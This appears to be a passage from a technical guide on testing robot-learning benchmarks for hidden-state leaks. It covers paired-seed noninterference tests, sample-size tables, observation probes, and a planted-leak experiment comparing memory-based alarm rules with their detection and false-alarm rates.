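Without a shared seed, the tester has to run each world many times and compare how often each output occurs. Suppose a policy reaches left 50% of the time in one world and 60% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 390 runs in each world. With a shared seed, the tester needs far fewer. If the policy reaches left whenever a random number falls below a threshold, 10% of pairs differ, and 29 pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one that differs.

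### How many pairs to run

Suppose a leak changes the output in a fraction q of the cases that the tester samples. One pair misses it with probability 1 − q, so n independent pairs all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of detection, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

| Share of cases affected, q | Pairs for 95% detection | Pairs for 99% detection |
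|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If 299 pairs show no difference, the tester can say with 95% confidence that any leak affects less than 1% of such cases, but no number of pairs can show that none are affected.

The tester can often raise q by choosing better cases. The program that reads the cube's position from the simulator only when the vision software finds nothing does so in 5% of runs. A percept-noise sweep needs thousands of runs to detect it. With randomly chosen cases, 59 pairs are enough, and one pair is enough if the tester picks a case in which the vision software found nothing.

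The size of the change matters when the output is coarse. The planner that returns only "path found" or "no path" changes its answer when the edge of the hidden table crosses the middle of the one-metre line. If the edge starts at a random point and the tester moves it by 5 cm, it crosses the middle in about 5% of pairs, and the tester needs 59 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing the answer change at least once. If the tester instead draws a new random position, the edge crosses the middle in half of all pairs, and five pairs are enough.

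The calculation covers only the quantities the tester changes. Moving objects won't expose a tool that reads their mass, so the tester has to vary mass, friction, object identity and the success flag as well. The pairs also have to come from different scenes and tasks. If the leak occurs in only one task out of ten, 299 pairs from another task won't reveal it.

The tester can change many hidden objects at once and look for the cause only if the outputs differ. If one of 16 changed objects is responsible, the tester can find it in four more pairs by undoing half of the remaining changes each time. Hriţcu and colleagues similarly shrink each failing case automatically until it is small enough for a person to understand.

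### Probing the permitted inputs

A noninterference test misses leaks inside the permitted inputs, because the tester holds those inputs fixed while changing the hidden state. For example, if a simulated camera has no error, a policy that steers to the position in the image gives the same output before and after the change. The test misses an exact robot pose labelled "odom" for the same reason.

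Testers can examine that part with observation probes, the classifiers described earlier, which predict the hidden variable from permitted observations alone. The tester has to compare a probe's accuracy on new episodes with chance and with the accuracy that those observations should allow. Suppose the cube is at one of two visible positions 3 cm apart, and the camera has an error of 1.5 cm. One image then allows 84% accuracy, so a score of 84% is no cause for concern even though guessing would give only 50%, while a score of 99% shows that the simulated camera is too accurate.

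*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* reports a full set of probe results from 128 episodes of a task in which an early cue indicates which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to place it in. The robot waits once before the grasp and again before the placement.

| Phase | Grasp side (chance 50%) | Slot (chance 50%) | Hidden mode (chance 3%) | Mass group (chance 25%) |
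|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 100% | 100% | 10% | 26% |
| First wait | 53% | 51% | 4% | 23% |
| Grasp | 99% | 47% | 5% | 24% |
| Second wait | 51% | 46% | 3% | 18% |
| Placement | 49% | 100% | 4% | 26% |

The side and the slot are visible only during the cue and when the demonstrating arm moves to them, as the designers intended. If the hidden mode determines both, knowing the side and the slot leaves a quarter of the modes, and the best guess is right about 12% of the time. This could explain the 10% for the hidden mode, which would otherwise look suspicious next to 3%.

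With 128 episodes, a probe guessing between two options will usually score between 41% and 59%. The results for the waits are therefore consistent with no leak, but a weak leak could go undetected. Reliably distinguishing 55% accuracy from 50% takes about 780 episodes. A probe can also miss a leak because its classifier is too simple, and a successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

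### The planted-leak experiment

After finding three accidental flaws in their own benchmark, Li and colleagues planted a leak of known size in the task above. During the second wait, they raised the reported height of the object in the gripper by δ for one slot and lowered it by δ for the other. The readings had 2 mm of sensor noise. A policy is supposed to remember the slot during this wait, but the leak lets it infer the slot from the reported height.

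They used six values of δ, from 0 to 8 mm. For each value, they recorded a new dataset, trained 16 policies with different random seeds, and tested every policy in simulation with the same leak. In the table, a policy counts as correct if it chose the wrong slot in fewer than 5% of held-out cases at the first placement step. The second column shows how accurately the slot can be guessed, at best, from one height reading, calculated with the earlier formula for two noisy readings.

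| Shift δ | Best guess from one reading | Task success | Slot accuracy | Action error | Correct policies (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 50% | 59% | 68% | 0.107 | 5 |
| 0.5 mm | 60% | 52% | 68% | 0.116 | 5 |
| 1 mm | 69% | 61% | 79% | 0.053 | 7 |
| 2 mm | 84% | 83% | 93% | 0.015 | 15 |
| 4 mm | 98% | 84% | 95% | 0.022 | 14 |
| 8 mm | over 99.9% | 96% | 98% | 0.007 | 16 |

At 8 mm, the policies do better on every performance measure with the leak than without it. A researcher who looked only at these measures would conclude that the policies had improved.

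The smallest leaks had little effect on success, though they contained usable information. At 1 mm, a policy could identify the slot with 89% accuracy by averaging six independent readings. The policies either didn't learn to do this or benefited too little for the effect to show up in 16 runs. A probe might still have detected the 1 mm leak, but no probe results were reported for the planted leaks.

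### Three rules for raising an alarm

Li and colleagues tested for the leak by checking whether a policy chose the right slot without having stored it, the same mismatch that had revealed their camera-timing flaw. Their policies carry only one of 16 codes from each step to the next, so the researchers could measure everything a policy remembered.

They tried three rules, each of which applies only to correct policies:

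- The low-memory rule raises an alarm if the memory holds less than 0.9 bits during the second wait, when the slot requires one bit. The researchers fixed this rule before the experiment.
- The full-memory rule raises an alarm if the memory fails a check at any required point in the task, including the first wait and the grasp.
- The second-wait rule raises an alarm if the memory fails to identify the slot during the second wait.

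They wrote the last two rules after seeing the results. The table shows how many correct policies each rule flagged.

| Shift δ | Low-memory rule | Full-memory rule | Second-wait rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.5 mm | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1 mm | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 mm | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| 4 mm | 1 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| 8 mm | 0 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

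The low-memory rule flagged one of the 96 runs, which include the 16 without a leak and those with incorrect policies. The rule failed because the policies filled their memories with other information. At 2 mm, the memories of correct policies held between 1.0 and 2.7 bits, but in most cases those bits did not identify the slot. The amount a policy stores is therefore a poor indicator of whether it has stored the relevant information.

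The other two rules flagged more than half of the correct policies at 2 and 4 mm. These rates are imprecise because each comes from about 15 policies. A rate of 11 out of 15, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 89%.

At 8 mm, the second-wait rule caught only a quarter. The shift is four times the noise, so a policy can read the slot from the object's height early in the wait and copy it into memory. Because the memory then identifies the slot, the rule does not flag the policy. The full-memory rule still works, probably because it also checks the first wait, before the leak begins.

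To measure false alarms, the researchers applied both later rules to 1,432 separate runs that had no planted leak and were recorded before the rules existed. Of these runs, 627 had produced correct policies. Like the policies in the experiment, 166 of those were trained without extra supervision about future behaviour.

| Clean runs with correct policies | Full-memory rule | Second-wait rule |
|---|---|---|
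| Without extra supervision | 9 of 166 (5.4%) | 0 of 166 |
| All training methods | 51 of 627 (8.1%) | 18 of 627 (2.9%) |

The false-alarm rate could be above zero even with no alarms in 166 runs. By the formula for paired runs, a rule with a 1.8% rate would have a 5% chance of raising none. The rate also depends on how the policies learned, so a tester should measure it on clean policies of the same kind.

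Li and colleagues do not claim that an alarm proves a leak or that the absence of an alarm rules one out. In their theory, a policy that reproduces the demonstrator perfectly must have the necessary information in its memory or current observations. In the experiment, a policy can make up to 5% errors and still count as correct. If its memory of the slot is wrong 4% of the time, 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain, so its memory scores 0.76 on a check that requires more than 0.9, and the policy would trigger an alarm without any leak.

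Another weakness of the full-memory rule is that it compares one decision about the slot with memory at several other points. Most of its false alarms came from policies that remembered the slot but forgot which side to grasp from, which is a memory fault but not evidence of a leak. The researchers therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run an observation probe.

### Detection rates and false-alarm rates

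A leak test should be reported with both its detection rate on planted leaks and its false-alarm rate on clean runs, because either rate alone can make the test's alarms look more trustworthy than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 correct policies have a leak like the 2 mm one. At the rates measured above (73% detection and 5.4% false alarms), the full-memory rule would flag about 73 of the leaking policies and 49 of the 900 clean ones, so about two in five alarms would be false.

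Planted faults can also show which version of a test works best. Hriţcu and colleagues inserted known bugs into their abstract computers and timed how long random testing took to find each. One of the hardest to find let a program delete the record of where a subroutine should return. The basic version of the test didn't find it within the time limit. A version that compared more of the final state took 52 seconds on average, and the fastest of the six versions took 0.42 milliseconds.

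The basic version was slow partly because it compared only the computer's memory at the end, so it missed a secret that had leaked elsewhere unless the program later copied it into memory. Hriţcu and colleagues found that checking the effect of individual steps can be much more effective. For a robot, this suggests comparing each tool's reply rather than only the final command. If a grasp tool returns a leaked position but the policy ignores it in nine cases out of ten, comparing commands takes 29 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting the leak, while comparing the tool's replies takes one.

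An engineer can validate a noninterference test on the cube in the same way, by making the grasp tool mix in the true position with a weight of one tenth in a random 1% of cases. A batch of 299 pairs should raise an alarm about 95% of the time. If several batches in a row find nothing, the test is probably faulty. For example, the tools in the second run may still be connected to the original world.
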